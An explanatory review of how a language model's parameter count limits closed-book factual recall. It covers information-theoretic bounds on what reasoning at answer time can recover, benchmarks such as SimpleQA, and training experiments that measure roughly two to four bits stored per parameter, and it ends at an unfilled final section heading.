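# How parameter count limits factual recall, and what reasoning at answer time can and cannot add

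## What a language model stores and how its recall is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, computing at each step how probable every possible next piece is. Without documents, a search engine or other tools, it has to draw any fact in the answer from its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The facts a model can produce from its parameters alone are its parametric knowledge, and a question it must answer this way is a closed-book question. Small models generally do worse on such questions than large ones. Many recent models also write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. This has helped small models greatly in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear whether it helps them in the same way with facts.

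Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models roughly 1,300 factual questions. One of the questions was who first produced liquid helium. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes did so in 1908. GPT-4o, a large model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave both his name and the year. Google's Gemma-3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, named William Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh. Meta's Llama-3.2 3B, which has about three billion, answered "I don't know."

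A model can respond to a closed-book question with a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. The two small models lacked the same fact, or at least failed to produce it, but the results differ greatly for the person asking. Gemma named Ramsay and Rayleigh, real scientists who worked on gases at about the right time, so nothing in its reply reveals the error.

### Parameters, tokens and training

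Models handle text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. If many documents state who liquefied helium, giving a high probability to "Onnes" in the right context reduces the model's prediction error, and the adjustments store the fact in the parameters. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same parameters so that the model follows instructions and answers in a useful form. It also strongly influences whether the model guesses or abstains when it has no good answer.

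A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Its size can therefore be given as either a total or an active parameter count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. The active count largely determines how much computation each token requires. The total is the more natural measure for stored facts, because a fact can be stored in an expert that is used for only some tokens. Li's comparison of released models also suggests this.

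### Facts that a model cannot work out

One short procedure can add any two numbers between 0 and 999, so a model does not need to store the answers to all million pairs. Founding years have to be stored individually. Hunan Normal University was founded in 1938, a year that cannot be worked out from its name or by arithmetic, and knowing the founding year of every other university in China would hardly help.

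Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their model of arbitrary facts, the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers, independently of every other question. Birthdays nearly fit this model. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which has roughly 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

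The same model also miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, answering 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning helped because the question contains everything needed for the answer, although the tokens hide the individual letters. Reasoning cannot recover a birthday this way if the parameters do not hold the date. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already drawn a similar distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones such as arithmetic.

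Some questions require both recall and reasoning. The age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, was 30 years. A model can calculate this, but it must first recall their birth years, which are arbitrary. Other facts are partly guessable. Li asked models for the research field of a named computer scientist, and also required a paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model that had never encountered the person could score by naming a popular field.

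Information theory measures, in bits, the part of a fact that can't be guessed. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and choosing among *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. Li applies this to founding years. A model with a general sense of history can narrow the year to between about 1500 and the present, which leaves roughly 500 candidates. Picking the right one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. A birthday, with 365 candidates, takes about 8.5. A model that already has the correct decade needs only another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to identify the year.

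The average number of bits needed to store a fact is given by Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate *i*. It equals log₂ *n* when all *n* candidates are equally likely, which is rare, and is smaller otherwise. More universities date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth, so a founding year probably takes somewhat under 9 bits. That is still well above zero, and better reasoning does not reduce it.

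A million founding years, at 9 bits each, take up 9 million bits. That is not much for a model with billions of parameters, since training experiments suggest that each parameter can store very roughly two to four bits. Space is tight because founding years are a tiny part of what people have written down, and the same parameters must also hold grammar, vocabulary and the procedures for reasoning, coding and following instructions.

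### How the parameters hold an association

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which two kinds of component alternate. Attention components move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward components, often called MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. A common account treats the feed-forward components as a memory of keys and values. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives the example of "capital of France" as a key and "Paris" as its value.

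In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) disabled parts of the computation one at a time to trace how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, feed-forward components add many attributes to the internal representation of the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the words closest to that representation in GPT-J included "quarterback", "NFL" and "career". The relation, such as "is owned by", then passes to the last position in the sentence. Attention components in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, which for Beats Music is Apple. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60 per cent.

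There is good evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls it strong, but the pattern may not hold in every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment on 17 models. GPT and Llama models behaved as expected, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers did. In one test, however, cutting off those attention layers barely changed the result, and the effect appeared only with a more forceful intervention. Even Geva and colleagues found that attention components often hold subject-attribute pairs. The exact location matters less for how much a model can store, because attention and feed-forward layers both consist of parameters.

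### Why most facts are rare

People write far more about a few things than about most others. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the word at rank *r* occurs about 1/*r* times as often as the most common one, and the popularity of people, places and organisations follows a similar pattern. If the most popular entity appeared in a million documents, the thousandth would appear in about a thousand and the millionth in about one. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large collection of text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. Facts that few training documents state are called long-tail facts, and they far outnumber familiar ones.

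Even a famous subject has facts that are rarely mentioned. Li measured what share of models correctly answered questions about the names of institutions, landmarks and places, and questions about their founding years. For obscure entities, those with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, the averages were close, at 30 per cent for names and 26 per cent for years. For prominent ones, with articles in 16 or more, the average was 73 per cent for names but only 47 per cent for years. Thousands of documents may mention a well-known bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

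Recall also depends on the type of fact. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns. Li's explanation is that bibliographies repeat a journal's name next to a date, whereas a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of one article. Li inferred this without a direct count of how often the training data stated each fact. The explanation does fit how pretraining works, because each fact needs its own mentions. Training on a passage that names a town without its founding date does not adjust the model's parameters towards that date.

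### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Two widely used closed-book tests draw mostly on this long tail. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. Typical questions are who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people.

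Hired annotators wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, with a web page to support it. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. Questions also had to be hard for the models of the day, with at least one of four responses from OpenAI models being wrong. A third annotator answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and Wei and colleagues used the disagreements to estimate that about 3 per cent of the set was faulty.

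Another language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it also names Weghorst. Advice to look up the answer online is graded as not attempted, which counts as an abstention.

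Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found the original SimpleQA set repetitive, with 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities alone. They cut it to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, and dropped or corrected questions on which sources conflicted. They dropped another 809 because the source sites restrict the use of their pages for AI.

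The grading also changed. Many numerical answers now have an accepted range. For example, the reference answer for the number of United Nations volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted.

The team classified only 3.7 per cent of the remaining questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3 per cent as involving more than one step. Models with search tools score almost perfectly, so the test is hard because models without them lack access to the facts. At several stages, Haas and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that a model lacks half of the facts people ordinarily ask about.

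A wrong answer also doesn't show by itself that a model was too small, because its training text may never have contained the fact. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes this less likely with a closed-book test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training data. Wikipedia is also a source for most SimpleQA questions, about 3,500 of them. But even when the training text did contain the fact, the model may have failed to store it, or stored it and failed to produce it.

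### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning at answer time is text that a model generates before its final answer. It does not change the parameters, but each new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. DeepSeek-R1 could count the letters in a word because it first spelled the word out, which made each letter a separate token.

Reasoning before answering can improve factual recall more than one would expect. Li found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 abstained when asked who compiled the Japanese poetry anthology *Hyakunin Isshu*, but correctly named Fujiwara no Teika with reasoning switched on. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect systematically in three models that can run with reasoning on or off. All three recalled more facts with it on, and the gain was no smaller on simple questions with no steps to work through.

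Since the parameters were the same in both modes, the models must already have encoded the additional facts but failed to recall them when answering directly. This leaves two questions about small models. Does the number of parameters limit how many facts a model can encode? And can any amount of reasoning make up for a fact that is missing from the parameters?

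## Mathematical limits on storing and recovering a fact

Part of the answer comes from simple counting. Suppose a model has to store F unrelated facts, each worth b bits. Those facts could have turned out in 2^(Fb) different ways, and the model needs different parameter values for each of them. If two versions of the world led to the same parameters, the model would give the same answers in both, and in at least one of them some answer would be wrong. If each parameter holds at most R bits, N parameters have at most 2^(RN) distinguishable settings. RN therefore has to be at least Fb, which gives

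N ≥ Fb / R

A century has about 36,500 days, so specifying a birth date within it takes log₂ 36,500 ≈ 15.2 bits, and the birth dates of a billion people take about 15.2 billion bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs at least 7.6 billion parameters for these dates alone.

Mathematics alone sets only a loose upper limit on R. A parameter stored in 8 bits of memory cannot hold more than 8 bits of information, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). At that limit, the billion dates would fit into 1.9 billion parameters. The tighter limit of 2 bits is partly empirical, because it comes from their training experiments. The counting argument does not rule out a better training method that reaches 3 or 4 bits.

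Li divides a model's parameters into three shares: one for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning, and one for language. Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, which leaves more room for facts or allows a smaller model. The share for facts cannot fall below Fb/R.

### Facts that overlap or can be guessed

The product Fb assumes that the facts are independent, so learning one doesn't help with the rest. But Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies include a fact that follows from another. A program randomly picks each person's birth date from 67,200 options, birth city from 200, university from 300, major from 100 and employer from 263, which comes to about 47 bits per person. The person's working city is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. It adds no bits per person, because one list of 263 employers and their cities covers everyone.

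Spelling works similarly. A model has to learn the letters of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" only once. After that, storing the university of each additional graduate takes only the about 8 bits needed to identify one university among 300.

For facts in general, the joint entropy of all the answers takes the place of Fb:

N ≥ H(A₁, …, A_F) / R

Here A₁ to A_F are the answers. Their joint entropy, H, equals Fb if the facts are independent and all candidate answers are equally likely, and otherwise it is smaller. For example, siblings often share a surname and a birthplace, and a railway town probably dates from around the time the line opened. Such regularities reduce the storage a model needs, but they help little in predicting a stranger's exact date of birth.

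### Storing facts approximately

The count also assumes exact recall. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how much memory a model saves by allowing some mistakes. They consider a model that judges whether a statement is one of the facts in its training data, when true statements are rare among plausible ones. A model that accepts every true statement and wrongly accepts a share ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

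A model that accepts every true statement and 1 per cent of false ones (ε = 1 per cent) needs 6.6 bits per fact. For a birth date, such a model would accept the right day along with about 365 wrong ones. Choosing the right day from among those takes another 8.5 bits, which brings the total back to about 15.2. The memory requirement falls further if the model may also reject true statements. A model that rejects half of them and accepts 1 per cent of the false ones needs 2.3 bits per fact. If the model must accept no false statements, the memory needed per fact grows without limit as the number of plausible false statements increases.

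Log-loss is a standard training penalty that is severe for confident mistakes. Guo and Li also prove that the best strategy under log-loss for a model with too little memory is to give every true statement the same high confidence, and to give some false statements exactly that confidence too. If the model stores s bits per fact, the fraction of false statements that get this confidence is 2^(−s), or one in eight at 3 bits.

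If some false statements received a middling score that no true statement received, the model could reduce its penalty by lowering those scores to zero, without storing anything more. The false statements that keep a positive score are therefore the ones the model cannot tell apart from true ones, and no confidence threshold will remove them without removing the facts as well.

Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicts, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The models used about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum. The results fit the theory less closely when training put little weight on recognising the true strings, because the scores of both true and false strings then spread out.

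They also fine-tuned a Qwen model with two billion parameters on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers. The results were similar, but each trainable parameter held only 0.17 to 0.27 bits, roughly a tenth of what the small transformers achieved. Their method, LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed, so we can probably infer little about pretraining from these figures. But they illustrate that a model can use far less memory for a particular set of facts than its parameter count suggests.

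### Reasoning as repeated queries to a fixed model

The limits so far concern what the parameters store. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove a limit on what reasoning can recover from the parameters. They use Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, with m candidate answers to each question and A as the correct one.

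In these limits, reasoning is a procedure that sends the model a series of queries, each of which may depend on the question and all earlier replies. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the procedure computes its final answer from the transcript of queries and replies. This definition covers both a single long chain of reasoning and the method of sampling many answers and choosing the most common one. The procedure may read the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate answer, but it may not consult any outside source.

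Write M for the trained model, T for the transcript and Y for the final answer. The true answer can then influence the final one only through this chain:

A → M → T → Y

A person's true birth date affects the model through the training data, the model affects the transcript, and the transcript determines the answer. If the birth date could change after training while the parameters stayed the same, the model would still produce every possible transcript with the same probability. Zhao and colleagues prove this one query at a time. The procedure chooses each query from the question and the earlier replies, and each reply depends only on the query and the parameters, so the true date has no further influence at any step.

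The mutual information I(A; M) measures, in bits, how much the trained model reduces uncertainty about the true answer. For a birth date it lies between 0 and 15.2. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, mutual information cannot increase along such a chain. For any given question,

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

This formula does not include the number of queries. However long a model reasons, its final answer cannot carry more information about the birth date than its parameters do.

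### From missing information to wrong answers

Fano's inequality, another standard result, converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. In Zhao and colleagues' version, with information in bits,

Pr(Y ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

If a model holds 1 bit about a birth date, the bound is 1 − 2/15.2, or about 87 per cent. The model will fail to give the right date at least that often, however long it reasons, counting abstentions as failures.

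A small model could easily be in this position. Take 500 million parameters that store 2 bits each, and suppose the model has to cover the billion birth dates from the earlier example. It can then hold at most 1 bit per date on average. In general, a model's average information about F independent facts is at most RN/F bits, so its average error is at least

1 − (RN/F + 1) / log₂ m

This combines the counting argument with Zhao and colleagues' theorem. More parameters lower the minimum error, but longer reasoning does not change it. The model could also divide its memory unevenly, storing 6.6 per cent of the dates in full and nothing about the rest, which would still average 1 bit per date.

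The bound is loose when the model holds no information at all. It then gives a minimum error of 1 − 1/15.2, or about 93 per cent, but a model with no information can only guess, and a random guess among 36,500 days is wrong 99.997 per cent of the time. The slack comes from one step in the proof. If P is the probability of error, the exact argument contains the entropy of whether the answer is right or wrong, h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). Zhao and colleagues replace it with its largest possible value, 1 bit. When an answer is almost certain to be wrong, h(P) is close to zero, so this gives away nearly a whole bit. Keeping the term gives a sharper condition:

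(1 − P) log₂ m − h(P) ≤ I(A; M)

| Bits held about the birth date | Minimum error, simplified bound | Minimum error with h(P) kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 27% | 28% |

The simplification matters most for facts a model has barely stored, which are of most interest here. It makes little difference from about 5 bits upwards.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a version that separates wrong answers from abstentions. If a model attempts a share *w* of such questions, the share of all questions it gets wrong is at least *w* − (I(A; M) + 1)/log₂ m. With 1 bit per birth date, a model that answers every question gets at least 87 per cent wrong, and one that answers half gets at least 37 per cent of all questions wrong. Longer reasoning that leads a model to attempt more questions therefore raises the minimum share of wrong answers, unless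 the model already held more information than it used. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models to see whether longer reasoning has this effect.

Abstaining on the right questions also takes information. With an average of 1 bit per date, a model that never gives a wrong date can answer correctly for at most 6.6 per cent of people. A model that answers for everyone, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, can reach 9.6 per cent. As in Guo and Li's result, a model short of memory recalls more if it also makes confident mistakes.

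### What longer reasoning can still add

The theorem limits accuracy by the information in the parameters, which may be much more than a model's direct answers reveal. If the parameters encode a birth date but the model fails to produce it in one pass, I(A; M) is high and reasoning may recover the date. The gains that Gekhman and colleagues measured with reasoning switched on are therefore compatible with the theorem. Mutual information also counts a date that the model produces at once the same as one that takes thousands of queries to extract.

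Reasoning can also derive facts from other facts. Zhao and colleagues write such an answer as A = f(c, K), where c is the question, K is the background knowledge it requires and f is the reasoning. For the age gap between George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry, K is their two birth years. The data-processing inequality still holds, but I(A; M) is large when the parameters store both years, even if no training document stated the gap. Li removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements, because they test reasoning more than memory.

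If one candidate answer is correct 90 per cent of the time, a model that always names it will be 90 per cent accurate without storing anything about the particular case. When the candidates are not equally likely, Zhao and colleagues give the minimum error as (H(A) − I(A; M) − 1)/log₂ m, where H(A) is the entropy of the answer given the question. If the answer is highly predictable, H(A) is small and the bound is weak.

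If the model can query an outside source O, such as a search engine, the limit becomes I(A; (M, O)), the information about A in the model and the source together. A search result that states the birth date supplies all 15.2 bits, however small the model is. Longer reasoning can then help the model find the right page and interpret it.

Zhao and colleagues use these exceptions to distinguish two cases. A question is compute-limited for a model if the model has access to enough information but has not yet extracted or used it, so more reasoning may help. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is an example. A question is information-limited if the available information is too weak, which more reasoning alone cannot fix. Many questions are limited in both ways.

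To illustrate the distinction, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding and piecing together obscure information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut the wrong-answer share from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the wrong-answer share by more than 10 percentage points.

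This demonstration is rather imperfect. With search, extra computation can also bring in new documents, so the gain does not come purely from better use of information the model already had. An information shortage would produce flat accuracy without search, but so could reasoning that is poor at retrieving what the model's parameters hold. I(A; M) is an average over the ways the facts and the training could have turned out, and nobody can read it directly off a finished model. The two categories help explain why a model might fail, but it is much harder to tell which one applies to a particular wrong answer.

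### Facts missing from the training data

Even a model with unlimited room cannot store a fact it never encountered. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) link such missing facts to the errors of base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. They prove that a base model's rate of wrong answers is, roughly, at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

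The argument uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If someone draws many facts at random, some of them repeatedly, the share of draws whose fact appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new. A large share of facts that appear once in the training data therefore suggests that many others are missing. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing facts as if someone chose them only after training, so nothing in the model can distinguish the correct birthday from the 364 wrong ones. A base model imitates its training text, so it names a date about as often as that text does, and the date is nearly always wrong.

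In full, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here s is the share of the n training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and e is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. For birthdays e is 364, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point. The third term subtracts about 12 points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion, so the theorem is useful only for large training sets.

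The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's own outputs and how often real training examples fall among the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/e. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the prediction error, and training would normally have done so already.

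Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a model that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear once, and guesses at random on the rest. All of its errors concern facts it never encountered, so the theorem does not imply that base models are wrong about facts that appear once. The construction places no limit on memory, so this minimum error rate applies to models of every size. A small model that lacks room for some of the facts it encountered can be expected to do worse.

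The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the data contain mistakes or state the same fact in several ways. Calibration is the assumption that matters most for finished products, because post-training can change it. In the 2025 version of the work, Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in its database, does well-formed sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it cannot supply a birthday that is missing from its database. Developers have less reason to train models to abstain when tests give no credit for it.

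The theorem gives no useful minimum error rate for facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the theorem without questions or abstentions, noted that references to books and articles also tend to appear more than once, yet models have often invented them. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Limited capacity could also contribute, since even a title that appears ten times in the training text has to share the model's capacity with everything else.

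## Training experiments that measure bits per parameter

The counting argument does not establish how many bits a parameter holds in practice. This is hard to measure in released models, because outsiders rarely know which facts the training text contained or how often each one appeared. Researchers instead train models from scratch on facts they have generated, so they know how many bits the data contain and can work out how many of those bits a model has stored.

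### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li took this approach in 2024 with their invented biographies. A typical one starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The attributes and a randomly chosen pronoun together contain 47.6 bits of information per person. A program rewrote each biography every time it appeared in training, choosing from 50 sentence templates per attribute and shuffling the sentences, so memorising any particular wording was of little use.

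The number of stored bits comes from the model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct text. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of q still lacks −log₂ q bits. A birth date in these biographies is worth 16 bits. If the model gives the right date a probability of 1/4, it lacks 2 of these bits and has stored 14. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss only over names and attributes, since a model that can predict a stock phrase has learned nothing about Anya. The number of bits per parameter is then

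R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L₁) + (log₂ S₀ − L₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and log₂ S₀ is the information in one person's attributes (47.6 bits). L₁ and L₂ are the average losses, in bits, on a person's name and on all their attributes together. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a model with these losses must contain roughly this much information, however it stores that information.

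Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, whether or not the wording varied, the models peaked at about 2 bits per parameter regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. If the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. After seeing each fact only 100 times, they peaked at about 1 bit per parameter.

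A model can have a low loss on the biographies and still fail to answer questions about them, so Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Most models could answer from nearly everything they had stored, and only those filled to the limit lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. This result depended heavily on the varied wording of the biographies. When every person had one fixed biography, models stored almost as many bits, but the same kind of fine-tuning recovered practically none of the facts. Such a model can complete the original sentence with the person's birth date but fails when asked for the date directly.

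### More parameters or more computation

With enough training, the 2-bit figure barely depends on the type of transformer. After 1,000 exposures, models built like Meta's Llama or Mistral reached it, and so did a version of GPT-2 without feed-forward layers. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama design, a gap Allen-Zhu and Li traced to Llama's more complicated feed-forward layer, which takes longer to train. Removing GPT-2's feed-forward layers reduced its capacity at 100 exposures by more than a third.

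They also built mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token. Capacity dropped by a factor of 1.5 after 100 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000, leaving roughly 1.5 bits per parameter, counting both active and inactive ones. If capacity depended on active parameters, it should have dropped more than elevenfold. The total parameter count is therefore a much better guide than the active count to how many facts such a model can store.

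A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one, so it does more computation with the same parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary models with models that loop four times, at sizes from 1 million to 40 million parameters, on biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

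Looping did help the models use what they had stored. In one task, a model had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in a single step, using rules it had learned in training. On the longest expressions, a three-layer model scored 11 per cent with one pass and 92 per cent with four. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the looped one and has more parameters, scored 35 per cent. Looping differs from written reasoning because it happens inside the network, during training as well as afterwards, but the result is still consistent with the data-processing inequality.

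### Fewer bits for each parameter

People who run small models on their own computers often quantize them, which means rounding the parameters so that each uses less memory. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters. At 8 bits, the models kept practically all their facts, even when they had stored as many as they could. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

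At Allen-Zhu and Li's rates, a gigabyte of memory can store about 1 billion bits of facts as 500 million 16-bit parameters, 2 billion bits as a billion 8-bit parameters, or 1.4 billion bits as two billion 4-bit parameters. For recall alone, then, an 8-bit model uses limited memory better than a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, and they suspected that good 4-bit models would also need low precision during training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this on models with 2.5 million to 50 million parameters, giving each slightly more biographies than it could hold. Models trained at 8 bits kept at least 93 per cent of the capacity of 16-bit models at the three smaller sizes and 75 per cent at the largest. At 4 bits, the share fell from 89 per cent in the smallest model to 32 per cent in the largest. Ternary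 models, in which almost every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, kept between 6 and 36 per cent. Rounding models to fewer than 4 bits after training left no measurable capacity with any method they tried.

Unstable training caused much of the capacity loss in the larger ternary models. They first stored many facts, then lost most of them as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, passed through a harmful range. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised ternary capacity by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million, to about a quarter of what 16-bit models store. Models with fewer facts to learn also did much better.

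These losses barely showed in perplexity, the usual measure of a model's quality, which reflects its average prediction error. Up to 25 million parameters, the ternary models had lost between 64 and 91 per cent of the capacity, but their perplexity was only 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the 16-bit models. A developer who checks only the perplexity of a compressed model could easily miss that it has lost most of its facts.

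### Random strings and the 3.6-bit figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704.

One study measured memorization separately from generalization, because a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized the number or calculated it. The measure is based on compression, since a text can be written in fewer bits when a model predicts it well. It compares how far the trained model can compress a text with how far a reference model that captures only the general patterns in the data can compress it. The trained model's additional saving counts as memorization. Random strings have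 no general patterns, so every bit saved on them must come from memorization.

As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the memory each parameter used but raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On the two largest datasets, one model memorised about 18 and 45 per cent less than its plateau. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each of the 8 million strings in the largest dataset only about 250 times. Morris and colleagues expect more training would have closed the gap.

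Models trained on ordinary web text behaved differently once they reached capacity. While the dataset was small, they memorised individual passages. Their predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. With enough text, the models could correctly continue passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a model at capacity has to save space by storing what passages have in common. This helps it retain grammar and common knowledge, which many passages share. It doesn't help with a detail that occurs in only one passage, such as a stranger's date of birth, which is probably among the first things the model loses.

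### The smallest transformer for a set of facts

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seemed to challenge the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. The researchers looked for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of facts without error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a randomly chosen object, in the form (Paris, capital of, France). They searched widely for the best training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

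A one-layer model's width is the length of the list of numbers with which it represents each token. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

width ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Each extra unit of width multiplied the number of facts the model could store. Basareh and colleagues suggest that large language models may be able to store substantially more than earlier experiments implied.

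But the formula leaves out most of the parameters. Every entity in these models has its own token, and the embedding table stores a separate list of numbers for each token. For the dataset of 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 parameters, while the embedding table had around 316,000. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. To store them without the embedding table, the layers would have had to hold about 150 bits per parameter, which is impossible when each parameter is a 16-bit or 32-bit number. When Basareh and colleagues count all parameters, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets.

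In another experiment that supports this reading, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the embedding table. The smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to 45. The total number of parameters needed works out at about 56,000 with 9,216 entities and 34,000 with 96. The facts contain half as many bits with 96 entities because there are fewer objects to choose from, so the model stores 1.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2.2 with 9,216 entities. A model can evidently store facts in either its embeddings or its layers, but it needs about the same number of parameters per bit.

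### Why the estimates differ

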